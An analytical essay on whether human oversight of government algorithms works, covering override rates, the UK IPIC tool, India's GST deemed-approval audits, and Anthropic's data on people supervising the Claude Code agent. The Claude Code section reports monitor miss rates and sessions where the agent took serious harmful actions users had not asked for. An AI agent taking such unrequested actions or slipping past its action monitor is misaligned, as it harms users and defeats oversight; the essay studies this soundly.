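In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world on such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing on research of this kind, Green argues that they all assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which most of the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably.

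People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and many do so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. An official with a veto may therefore block good proposals as well as let bad ones through, so a high override rate is not evidence of good oversight.

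Green also doubts the usual remedies. Some studies found that explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He thinks the deeper difficulty is the task itself, because authorities adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

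His second objection is that requiring an official to oversee the algorithm reassures the public and makes a flawed system easier to adopt, while letting the authority blame the official when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A manager could similarly blame an official who missed the deadline to object.

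Green proposes "institutional oversight" before an authority adopts a system, rather than removing the humans or banning all algorithms. The authority would first have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm for the decision, considering how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned however accurate the technology became. If the authority wanted officials to oversee the algorithm, it would need evidence that they could. It would test this in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring the results once the system was in use.

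The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

For the café licence, this approach might lead to less human involvement. Checking whether a business has insurance requires little discretion, and Green accepts that a trustworthy algorithm could make such decisions largely alone. He also warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. Stopping a benefit because a recipient did not answer a letter may require an official to consider why. Green would leave that decision mainly or solely to people, and use an algorithm only if research showed that it helped.

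Walter (2023) reaches a similar position in a policy brief that criticises the AI Act for ignoring human error. He would use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. An authority would therefore have to show through testing that an objection window prevents harm before counting it as a safeguard.

One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. He cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020). A technical fault had caused the county's software to show staff some incorrect risk scores, and the staff overrode many of them. They had other information about the families, so they did not have to judge the score on its own. Similarly, an official is more likely to catch a wrong licence cancellation if she can telephone the insurer than if she sees only the words "no matching policy found".

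Better design may also help. Green says it is an open question how far oversight can improve, and he points to promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Under a default-to-execute procedure, this cannot happen in any case the official does not open. In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This gives some support to laws that make a named official responsible, but only if she has enough time to read the files.

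Oversight can serve purposes other than accuracy. A recipient may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can respond to them, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. Green answers that even perfect oversight of each decision would not justify an algorithm that the authority should never have used. This argument is convincing for facial recognition, where people object to the use itself, but less so for an insurance check, where they mainly object to misspelled names in the register.

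Institutional oversight can also fail. A council can approve software that a faulty update later breaks, and elected members with a long agenda may approve a technical report without reading it. Continued monitoring would deal with some of these problems, but someone still has to examine individual cases to find the mistakes.

### From minutes to days

The participants in these experiments had seconds or minutes to react, while an official may have fourteen days, so some of the results probably carry over poorly. The official can ask a colleague, request a document or come back to a difficult file the next morning. The failures that Olson and Sarter found under time pressure should be less common in an office with enough staff, but they could return if officials leave fifty files until the last afternoon.

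A long window also gives people time to put things off. Shu and Gneezy, in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), gave people pastry shop vouchers valid for either three weeks or two months. People with the longer deadline were more confident that they would use the voucher, but only 6% did, compared with 31% of those who had three weeks. Officials have supervisors and calendars, and reviewing files is their job, so the difference is probably smaller for them. Still, doubling an objection window may not double the chance that someone reads the file.

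Laboratory participants also have the task in front of them and know that a researcher is watching. Even the drone operators who missed a cancelled target were at their screens when the weapon fired. In an office, the official may be on holiday, or the alert may have gone to someone who no longer works there. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how many mistakes people catch in the files they read than of how many files they read.

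An authority could measure both in its own office. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could mix made-up, incorrect benefit cuts in with the real proposals and count how many its officials stop, as long as the software cannot carry out the made-up ones. If the test ran for the full objection window, a file that nobody opened would count as a miss.

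## Records of how often officials object

Testing officials with planted errors would show how many mistakes they catch, but the public usually learns only the override rate, or how often officials change the computer's result. Critics of human oversight often cite three European examples. Clerks in Poland reportedly changed about 0.6% of the profiles that software gave to unemployed people, prison staff in Catalonia reportedly disagree with a risk tool in about 3% of cases, and Spanish police reportedly keep about 95% of the scores in a domestic violence system. An official handles each case in these systems, so the decisions don't strictly take effect by default, but the rates give some idea of how often people depart from a computer's result.

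### Where the three European figures come from

Polish job centres used their profiling system between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, which scored every answer from 0 to 8 and used the result to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were assigned the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that studies automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that people in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to it.

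*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes frontline workers profiling every unemployed person in the country, so the 0.6% is a share of a large total. The figure appears to come from a 2015 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. If so, it covers only about the system's first year.

Clerks left nearly all of the software's profiles unchanged, even though many job centres did not trust it. In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The job centres that called it useless probably had some reason other than confidence in the software for leaving its results alone.

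The rate may also leave out disagreement that clerks expressed before the algorithm produced a profile. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, and a clerk who could guess the outcome might choose a different answer and get a different profile without overriding anything. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and the algorithm that arose during the algorithm's development. Clerks could not see these discrepancies and would have passed them on when they accepted a result.

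Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in statute which data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the system ended the following year.

Catalonia's tool, RisCanvi, estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Euronews (2024) reports that it scores each prisoner on 43 risk factors, and that an external audit by Eticas estimated it had directly affected roughly 7,713 people as of 2022. Justice professionals make the final decision. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* notes that their evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. The commonly quoted 3% rate of disagreement is only a rough guide, because it is usually given without a period or a number of assessments.

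Each assessment is valid for six months, so a prisoner with a long sentence can account for many assessments, while another may have none. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) describes 7,302 prisoners who were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785, or 79%, had no valid assessment at the time. An override rate leaves these prisoners out because staff had no valid score to disagree with. The Catalan government also planned to update the algorithm in 2025, so an older rate may not apply to the new version.

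The Catalan authorities have some evidence that officials have good reason to agree with the software. Eticas' *e-Riscanvi* says the authorities tested it for 16 months on 675 prisoners, with a comparison group of 225, and reported that reliability rose from 67% with clinical judgement alone to 75% with the algorithm's support. If reliability means the share of correct predictions, a quarter were still wrong. Staff who changed 3% of results would have left most of the wrong ones in place, even if every change was right. But even a more attentive official could not have corrected all of them, because nobody can know for certain who will reoffend.

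Spain's VioGén has the best-documented rate and the oldest. Police ask a woman who has reported domestic violence a series of questions, and the software calculates her risk of further abuse. Officers check on her discreetly from time to time at the lowest scores, and may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her house at the highest. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so it covers cases from 2014 or earlier. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, repeats the figure and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

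In the other 5% of cases officers raised the score, according to a summary of Eticas's findings in the AI Incident Database, so the rate does not show how often officers thought a score was too high. Eticas also found that officers raised fewer scores when they felt overworked. This is more informative than the 95% figure, because overwork among officers does not make the software more accurate. Caseload records would be stronger evidence than officers' feelings about their workload, but outsiders have had little access to the system. The interior ministry never took up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential internal audit, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works. The government has since announced significant updates, according to Spain in English's *Spain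 overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025). A new count would be needed to show whether officers treat the revised scores differently.

### Three offices with the same override rate

A low override rate can mean that the software is accurate, that officials are not checking its proposals, or that objecting takes too much effort. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 proposals and stop 10. In the first, 12 proposals are wrong, and officials read every file and stop 10 of the 12. In the second, 100 are wrong, but officials open only 100 files, find 10 mistakes and stop them all. In the third, 100 are also wrong and officials notice every mistake, but each objection requires a long form, so they object only to the 10 worst.

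| | Accurate software | Inattentive officials | Costly objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals stopped, of 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong proposals that take effect | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Planted errors stopped, of 100 | 83 | 10 | 10 |
| Proposals a perfect second reviewer would reject | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Files opened | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Planted errors show that two of the offices have a problem, but not what the problem is. To find out, the authority needs to know how many files officials open and how long they spend on each. A long time proves little, because a file can stay open while the official is away. But an official who approves forty-page files in six seconds each cannot be reading them.

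In a blind second review, another official decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's proposal or the first official's decision. Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other, so the authority should also have two people independently review some of the same files. If the two reviewers disagree with each other in 8% of cases and with the software in 9%, the software may be about as good as a colleague. Blind review also works where nobody can plant a convincing error, such as in a case that depends on an interview.

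Accidental errors can also sometimes show whether officials are paying attention. Staff in Allegheny County's child welfare system overrode many faulty risk scores, which inattentive staff would not have done.

Recordings of officials' discussions can show why they agree or disagree. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. They justified departing from a score by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and particular risk factors. An override rate would have hidden this pattern, because a caseworker who ignores a mid-range score but happens to reach the same conclusion counts as agreeing with the software.

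### The Home Office tool for immigration cases

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to the ministry's description, reproduced in an ICO decision notice of November 2024, the tool recommends what immigration action staff could consider next by applying "business rules", which include or exclude records under certain conditions. This is meant to save caseworkers from searching for the next record to work on.

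The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says the training materials mention recommendations on deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. The tool processes data on people's health, vulnerabilities and time in detention, and in some cases GPS tag data on their movements. The Home Office would not say exactly which actions the tool can recommend, because it thought migrants might use the information to manipulate the system. Privacy International replies that a list of possible recommendations would not reveal how the tool arrives at them.

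The documents, as Privacy International describes them, confirm that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, because only officials who reject one must provide an explanation. Officials also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that both features push officials towards accepting. The explanation requirement clearly does, but the time limits could work either way. The longer period gives officials more time to switch to accepting, but it might also make rejection feel safer to an official who is unsure.

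The Home Office has told journalists that IPIC is a rules-based tool for prioritising work and that a human remains responsible for each decision. This responds to the charge that software is deciding cases by itself, but it doesn't address the unequal effort, since an official can be fully responsible for a decision and still find one answer much quicker to give. The documents describe the tool's design, but only a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would show how officials respond to it. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses for electronic monitoring.

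When rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, acceptance can work like a default even without a deadline. Suppose an official has 200 recommendations to review in a working day of 450 minutes, and reading each one takes two minutes, which leaves her 50 minutes. If accepting takes a single click and explaining a rejection takes ten minutes, she can reject five recommendations a day, or 2.5%, however many are wrong. If she notices that 20 are wrong, she has to accept 15 of them against her own judgement or fall behind. This is an approve-first procedure, because nothing takes effect without her click, but she still tends to accept the software's recommendation when she runs out of time.

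The Home Office has good reasons to ask officials why they reject recommendations. Explanations can help programmers correct the rules, and having to give them may discourage officials from overriding the tool out of prejudice. The department could keep these benefits by offering a short list of reasons for accepting or rejecting, or by also asking for an explanation in a random sample of acceptances. If it required a full explanation every time, officials would probably paste in the same sentence.

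Information about human review can be out of date by the time outsiders get it. Legal Action Group reports that the legal charity Public Law Project requested information from 2020 to 2022 about another Home Office tool, which selects marriages to investigate as possible shams. The ministry's equality assessment seemed to indicate that staff did not manually review every case the tool rated "red" before an investigation began. In early 2023 the Home Office disclosed that this review had been mandatory since "at least the end of 2021". The number of criteria the tool used had also dropped from eight to six. An override rate from before such a change would not describe the current procedure.

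### People who supervise AI agents

Some of the most detailed records of how people supervise software come from outside government. They are Anthropic's data on its own product, Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Under its original settings, the user had to approve each action. Users could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something went wrong, which is much like letting a government decision take effect unless an official objects within a very short time.

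Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of the agent's actions in advance in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

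The reasons for the interruptions partly support this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), but in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which doesn't necessarily mean they were checking for mistakes. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start. Anthropic cautions that the data come from one company's customers, that its own model classified the data, and that results from coding may not apply elsewhere.

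Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an override rate and then tests it with a planted error. Users approved 97% of requests to run an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. People who passively approve small steps can evidently still be critical of larger choices. Attention may not fully explain the difference, though, because a plan leaves more room for personal preference than a command does.

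The 3% rejection rate doesn't show how well people checked the commands, because nearly all of them may have been safe. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more requests.

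A separate program that checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded these sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

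Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default for many customers from 14 August 2026, so it stood to benefit if human review did poorly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual. An official reviewing a benefit cut has more time and a legal duty to get it right, but may also have dozens of files to review that day.

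Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant requests for approval wear people out and do not lead to safe behaviour. He also notes that the automated check let 11% of the dangerous commands through. If a benefits office screened 1,000 wrongful cuts with a second program that had the same miss rate, about 110 would take effect.

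## Permits issued when the deadline expires: evaluations and audits

Legislators adopt deemed approval to make officials decide sooner, but officials can respond by refusing applications they would otherwise have queried, asking for documents mainly to stop the clock, or working as before and letting more applications be approved when the deadline expires. An evaluation has to count all these responses, because decision times alone are misleading.

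Suppose a town decides 60 of 100 café licence applications on day 20 and the other 40 on day 60, so the average wait is 36 days. It then introduces deemed approval on day 30, and its officials work at the same pace as before. The 40 slow applications are now approved automatically on day 30, before any official has decided them, and this alone cuts the average wait by a third, to 24 days.

A useful evaluation would separate the applications that officials decided from those approved because the deadline expired. It would also look at when officials sent their refusals and requests for documents. If an office sends most of its requests on the last day, and the answers rarely change the outcome, it is probably using the requests to gain time. A rise in refusals is harder to interpret, because some of the applications may have deserved refusal. An evaluator could check how many refused applicants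 later won approval for the same plans.

Some of this evidence comes from India's registration system for its goods and services tax (GST). The tax portal automatically registers a business if the officer does not act in time, and the national auditor has counted some of the results. The auditor tested whether the software followed the rules, not whether the deadline made officers faster, so the audits provide more evidence about missed checks than about speed. They also cannot show how deemed-approval laws in the Netherlands and France, or permit deadlines in American states, have affected offices there.

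### How the portal registers a business

India introduced the tax on 1 July 2017, and businesses above a certain turnover must register for it. A registered business adds the tax to its invoices, and a registered buyer can usually deduct it from its own tax bill. This makes a registration valuable to fraudsters. *Guidelines for processing of applications for registration* (2023), from the central board for indirect taxes (CBIC), describes how holders of fake registrations issue invoices without supplying anything, so that dishonest buyers can claim the deduction.

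A business applies on a portal run by GSTN, the company that operates the tax's shared computer network, and the application goes to a central or state tax officer. Under Rule 9 of the Central Goods and Services Tax Rules, which ICAI, the accountants' institute, reproduces, the officer has seven working days to act. An officer who finds a problem can send the business a query. The business has seven working days to answer, and the officer then has another seven, so a single query can extend the procedure to 21 working days. The application succeeds if the officer misses either deadline.

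The limit is 30 days if an officer has to inspect the premises. According to GSTZen's *Verification of the application and approval*, this limit applies to applicants who have not verified their identity through Aadhaar, India's national identity number, and to those the portal's risk analysis selects. An officer can also inspect any other applicant's premises if a senior colleague approves. The inspector must upload a report with photographs at least five working days before the 30 days end.

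But if nobody inspects the premises or takes any other action, the application is still approved after 30 days. The portal can therefore register, without an inspection, the businesses that the authorities most want to inspect. In the worked calculation, the case for letting an unread action take effect weakened as the chance of a mistake rose. Under India's rule, officers get more time when the risk is higher, but the application is still approved if they do nothing.

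When the time runs out, the portal issues the registration certificate without an officer's approval. According to TaxGuru, an Indian tax website, the certificate states that it was issued on deemed approval and names no approving officer. The authorities can therefore count these registrations separately, but the certificate does not show whether an officer opened the file and decided not to act.

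### When the portal began to do this

The same TaxGuru article claims that deemed approval had been in the law from the start, but the portal had only just begun to apply it. VATupdate repeated the claim in October 2021. If the claim is correct, the portal began applying the rule more than four years after it was introduced.

CBIC's *Deemed approval of GST registration application filed during COVID / lockdown period* (2020), a letter the tax board sent to its officers on 17 July 2020, contradicts this. In it, the board explained that it had stopped deemed approvals on the portal from 25 March 2020 and that the three-day rule would resume on 1 August. The portal was therefore granting registrations by July 2020 at the latest, and almost certainly before the March lockdown, since the board would otherwise have had no deemed approvals to stop.

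Weaker sources suggest an earlier start. In *Deemed Registration*, Doddi (2018) asked on a tax forum how to obtain a number after the deadline, and another user replied that the system would generate it after the third working day. According to a TaxGuru article, before the lockdown the system granted approval on the fourth working day whenever officers were late. The three-day limit appears in CBIC's *Registration Rules*, an early version of the rules, but none of the official documents gives the date when the portal first applied it. The claim from 2021 may refer to a change in the certificate's wording or to the end of a fault, but it is wrong as a date for the first automatic registration.

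### The lockdown and the changing time limits

The Indian board stopped deemed approvals in March 2020 because people feared that applicants would misuse them while tax offices were closed or nearly empty. It reasoned that there were no working days during the lockdown, so the three-day deadline could not expire. Poland's new rule for small tax debts includes a similar pause for epidemics, whereas the board had to improvise one. A few registrations still went through during the lockdown for technical reasons, and the board told officers to inspect those premises where necessary.

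When the deadlines resumed after the pause, applications were approved in batches. Those pending on 30 June were approved automatically if officers had not processed them by 15 July. Later applications still pending on 31 July were to be approved that day. The board asked officers to clear the files by 30 July in a "special drive". For any file that officers did not reach in those weeks, the pause only delayed an unread approval.

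Over the same months the government changed the treatment of applicants who had not verified their identity through Aadhaar.

| From | Ordinary applicants | Applicants without Aadhaar verification |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 3 working days | No separate rule |
| 1 April 2020 | 3 working days | No deemed approval; inspection required, with 60 days to decide |
| 21 August 2020 | 3 working days | 21 days |
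| 22 December 2020 | 7 working days | 30 days |

The second row follows the national auditor's reading of the law and ignores the lockdown pause. West Bengal Commercial Taxes' *Deemed approval of Registration Application in Form GST REG-01* (2021) confirms the last change. For a few months in 2020, a business whose owner had not verified her identity could not lawfully be registered just because no official responded in time. Such registrations became lawful again on 21 August, although an inspection was still supposed to come first. The December change more than doubled the time for ordinary applications.

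### The review of registrations from autumn 2020

By November 2020, CBIC was worried about the 21-day rule. Its data suggested that between 21 August and 16 November the portal had automatically registered many unverified applicants when officers did not respond in time. On 27 November it issued its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for verification of taxpayers granted deemed registration* (2020), which ordered officers to check all these businesses within three weeks.

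Officers had to visit the main place of business and look for signs of real activity. They compared the size of the premises with the work the owner planned to do there, asked about employees and electricity bills, and checked who owned the building. A manufacturer had to have its machinery installed. Officers also asked for income tax returns, bank details and the source of the business's capital. An officer who found grounds for cancellation had to begin the ordinary cancellation procedure.

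In suspicious cases, the board let officers demand an explanation at once, without waiting for the visit. They could do so if a business had reported its sales for August or September but had not filed the return with which it pays the tax, or if the tax shown in the two returns differed by more than 100,000 rupees. These are sensible tests for fake invoicing, because a fraudster wants the sale to appear in the buyer's records without paying the tax on it.

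This examination was far more thorough than a desk officer could have done in 21 days, but it took place when the businesses could already issue invoices. Regional offices had to send the board weekly counts of completed checks, clean results and proposed cancellations. The published instruction contains only the blank form, and the board does not appear to have released the completed ones. Those would show how many businesses looked genuine on inspection after being registered because no official had objected in time, which is the figure that both defenders and critics of the rule most need.

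The board also told its offices that in future there "should not be any case" of deemed approval for unverified applicants, but it did not change the software to prevent this. In December the government kept the automatic approval and extended the time limit to 30 days.

### What the national auditor found

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 3 of 2023 (IT Audit)* (2023) examined the tax board's software. Of 278,732 applications in the board's database for 1 April to 20 August 2020, 34,227 (about 12%) had been approved because no official responded in time. This is the closest figure in the audits to a national rate, but the database covers only central tax officers, not those of the states. It's also a poor guide to ordinary months because the period includes the lockdown and the batches that the board approved in July.

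The auditor picked 225 of these 34,227 registrations at random and found that in 208 of them the applicant had not verified their identity and no officer had inspected the premises. The auditor concluded that, by law, none of the 208 should have been approved just because the deadline expired. The ministry accepted the finding and explained that GSTN had not activated Aadhaar verification until August 2020, and that the board's own system had followed in October.

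Applicants could not complete a check that the portal did not yet offer, so nearly all of them would have needed an inspection at a time when inspectors could barely travel. The auditor describes the result as a weakness in the software, which let registrations through without a mandatory check. But the board's letter of July 2020 had announced deemed approval for all pending applications, with no exception for unverified applicants. At least some of the 34,227 registrations therefore went through because senior officials had decided to approve them.

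The compulsory review that autumn did not cover these businesses either, because it included only registrations granted from 21 August, the day after the audit period ended. The auditor recommended inspecting the businesses. In August 2022, when the oldest of their registrations were more than two years old, the ministry replied that it had passed the recommendation to its policy staff.

Some registrations were also approved automatically even though an officer had objected in time. Between July 2017 and June 2021, officers sent queries in 72,955 cases in which the applicant never replied but still obtained a registration. Officers approved 15,727 of these, and the other 57,228 were approved automatically when the deadline expired. The ministry blamed a failure in the connection between GSTN's system and the board's. It did not explain the fault in detail, but most likely the system counting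 the days never recorded the query as an action.

The software was approving applications that officers had queried. The auditor had expected it to reject an application automatically if the applicant did not answer in time, as the original specification required. The ministry replied that the programmers had not built this in because Rule 9 sets no deadline for rejecting these applications. The auditor recommended adding a deadline to the rule. In another 767,328 cases, from July 2017 to March 2021, the database recorded neither an approval nor a rejection, so a count of deemed approvals alone would have missed them.

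Some applications never reached an officer. Founders could apply for tax registration through the corporate affairs ministry's portal while setting up a company. These applications arrived with the fields for identity checks and inspections empty, and the software could not assign them to anyone, so they were approved automatically when the deadline passed.

A contractor corrected the fault on 21 December 2020. The auditor later found 1,130 company applications filed from 21 August 2020 to the end of March 2021 that had succeeded without an identity check or an inspection. Of these, 978 came before the correction and 152 after it, a fall from about eight a day to one and a half. Giving each file to an officer seems to have helped a great deal, although the government lengthened the time limits in the same week and the number of new companies may have changed. The auditor concluded that officers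 had approved the 152 later registrations without the inspection.

The last and most troubling group consists of 883 cases in which a business was registered even though an officer had visited the premises and recommended rejection. The inspector's report went to a more senior officer, whose screen offered only a button to forward it, and then to the officer responsible for the decision, whom the software did not alert to the negative result. If that officer did nothing for 21 days, the application was approved automatically. The auditor could not determine whether officers had approved the 883 applications or they had been approved automatically when the deadline passed. The ministry said it was already considering adding an alert.

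| Registrations in the 2023 audit | Number | Who or what approved them |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from April to August 2020 that succeeded by silence | 34,227 | The deadline |
| Applicant never answered a query | 57,228 | The deadline |
| Applicant never answered a query | 15,727 | Officers |
| Company applications with no identity check or inspection | 1,130 | Officers in 152 cases; otherwise not stated |
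| Inspector had recommended rejection | 883 | Unknown |

The groups can overlap, so adding the numbers could count some cases twice. Most of the numbers come from searches of the whole database, but the auditor confirmed the details in small samples. For example, the auditor opened the files for eight of the 883 cases, all through an account for the Chennai region.

### The later audit

Three years later, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 20 of 2026* examined GSTN's own software and again looked for deemed approvals. In the state of Gujarat, the auditor found 41 applications in 2023–24 that were deemed approved more than 30 days after the applicant received a reference number. The auditor took this as a sign of slow processing. GSTN replied that officers now see how many applications are close to their deadline.

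Although 41 is much smaller than 34,227, it does not show that silence had become rare, because it covers only one state and leaves out every application that succeeded within the first 30 days, when the seven-day rule normally takes effect. Some of the 41 may also have been within the rules, because a query extends the deadline.

The auditor found larger gaps in the identity checks. The portal had told some applicants to attend a centre for fingerprint or similar biometric verification, and in 1,017 cases the applicant had failed the verification or not completed it. In a sample of 100 cases from Gujarat, 86 applicants had active registrations. GSTN confirmed in February 2025 that it had started blocking applications without completed verification. The auditor does not say how many of the 86 registrations an officer had approved and how many were approved automatically when the deadline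 expired.

GSTN's software for officers had the same fault that the earlier audit had found in the tax board's system. In a test, the auditor uploaded an inspection report that recommended rejection, and the software neither linked it to the application nor warned the officer who was about to decide. In both systems, an official's objection could therefore fail to reach the approval procedure. GSTN said in February 2026 that it had since added the warning.

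### Fraud that the default causes

A fake business that was registered because no official objected in time might have got past an officer as well. The tax board's 2023 guidelines describe frauds that a busy official could easily miss. Fraudsters used other people's identity numbers without their knowledge, forged electricity bills and rent agreements, and put one person's photograph on several Aadhaar cards under different names. In one recent case, they took poor people to an Aadhaar office, gave them a little cash under the pretence of a government scheme, and used their thumbprints to link their cards to new phone numbers. Whoever holds the phone can then receive the code that verifies the identity, and an officer checking the application sees a real person's details.

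Approval by default causes a fraud only if an officer who read the file would have stopped it. If inspectors visited 1,000 businesses that were registered because no officer objected in time and found 60 fakes, then visited 1,000 similar businesses that officers had approved and found 40, approval by default would account for roughly 20 of the 60. The other 40 would probably have been registered anyway. This comparison requires the two groups to be alike, and in India they may not be, since officers probably give more attention to applications that already look suspicious. The weekly forms from the 2020 review covered only businesses registered by default, so even the completed forms would provide only half of the comparison.

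The audits show that an officer's approval does not guarantee that anyone checked the application. Officers approved 15,727 applicants who had ignored their queries. In another test, the auditor examined 15 registrations that officers had approved and for which an inspection was mandatory, and found that six had been approved without one. The audits don't show how many of these businesses were fake. The auditor says a missing inspection raises the risk of fraud, but many honest businesses must also have registered without one.

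Several weaknesses in the portal would help a fraudster under either procedure. In tests for the 2026 report, the portal accepted verification codes sent to phones not linked to the applicant's tax number. It also accepted random company and director numbers and made-up Aadhaar enrolment numbers. GSTN replied that it had developed the phone check but could not use it until the income tax authority's data improved, and that the Aadhaar agency offered no way to check enrolment numbers. An attentive officer might look up a company number and find that it belongs to someone else, but approval through expiry of the deadline requires no such check.

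Honest mistakes get through in the same way. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 11 of 2019* (2019) found ten businesses in two offices that had joined a simplified tax scheme despite declaring construction work, which the scheme excluded. The portal had no check for this, and officers did not correct it within the three days they then had. By the time the ministry replied, seven of the ten had left the scheme, and one, which sold hosiery and leather, had declared construction by mistake. A simple check on the portal would have caught all ten, even if no officer read the applications.

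The clearest way the default can cause fraud is by rewarding fraudsters who send weak applications when they expect nobody to read them, as people feared would happen during the lockdown. Neither the auditor nor the board has published figures showing whether weak applications increased when offices were known to be busy.

Fraud that gets through does less harm if the authorities catch it soon afterwards, but an office must know it is responsible for the later check. The 2019 audit found that the system had assigned 3,161 of 16,352 taxpayers in one part of Bengaluru to the wrong local office, and the ministry said that 42,428 taxpayers nationally had no office yet. According to the 2023 report, 234,486 businesses that had filed no monthly tax returns before January 2020 were still registered in September 2021. The ministry replied that GSTN had since introduced bulk suspension for businesses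 that do not file.

### Orders never to let the deadline pass

In its 2023 guidelines, the board kept the deadline but tried to stop officers from relying on it. It told them to approve, reject or query every application in time, so that none was approved automatically "for want of timely action", and warned of consequences for gross negligence. Officers received a risk rating of high, medium or low for each application and had to pay special attention to the high-risk ones. If a business was still registered automatically without an inspection, the local office had to visit it within 15 days, and the regional head could examine why no one had acted before the deadline.

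The 15-day visit is a good safeguard because it takes place close to when a fake business could start issuing invoices. The order to avoid deemed approvals is riskier. An officer with ten unread files on the last afternoon can obey it by sending ten queries, which gives him at least another week, or by approving all ten without reading them. Approving them this way lowers the number of deemed approvals without reducing the number of unread ones, and it removes the label on the certificates that would have prompted the local office to visit.

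Officers appear to have sent too many queries. In April 2025 the board replaced the guidelines after applicants complained about the clarifications and extra documents that officers demanded. It told officers to request only the documents on the official list and not to raise queries based on presumptions, such as asking why an applicant lived in a different city from the business. The deadline was not necessarily the cause, since officers were also under pressure to find fraud. Counting queries by the day officers sent them would help separate the two explanations.

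### One registration, approved and then suspended

*GST Registration Auto-Approved Then Suspended*, by Paliwala, describes the case of Perumalla Venkata Suneel, a tax practitioner who applied for a registration in 2025. The officers did not act in time, so the portal registered him. On 23 July the tax office suspended the registration and sent him a notice proposing to cancel it. The notice listed the reason as "Others" and added the remark "REGISTRATION IS AUTO APPROVED. PLEASE BRING ALL DOCUMENTS AT OUR OFFICE."

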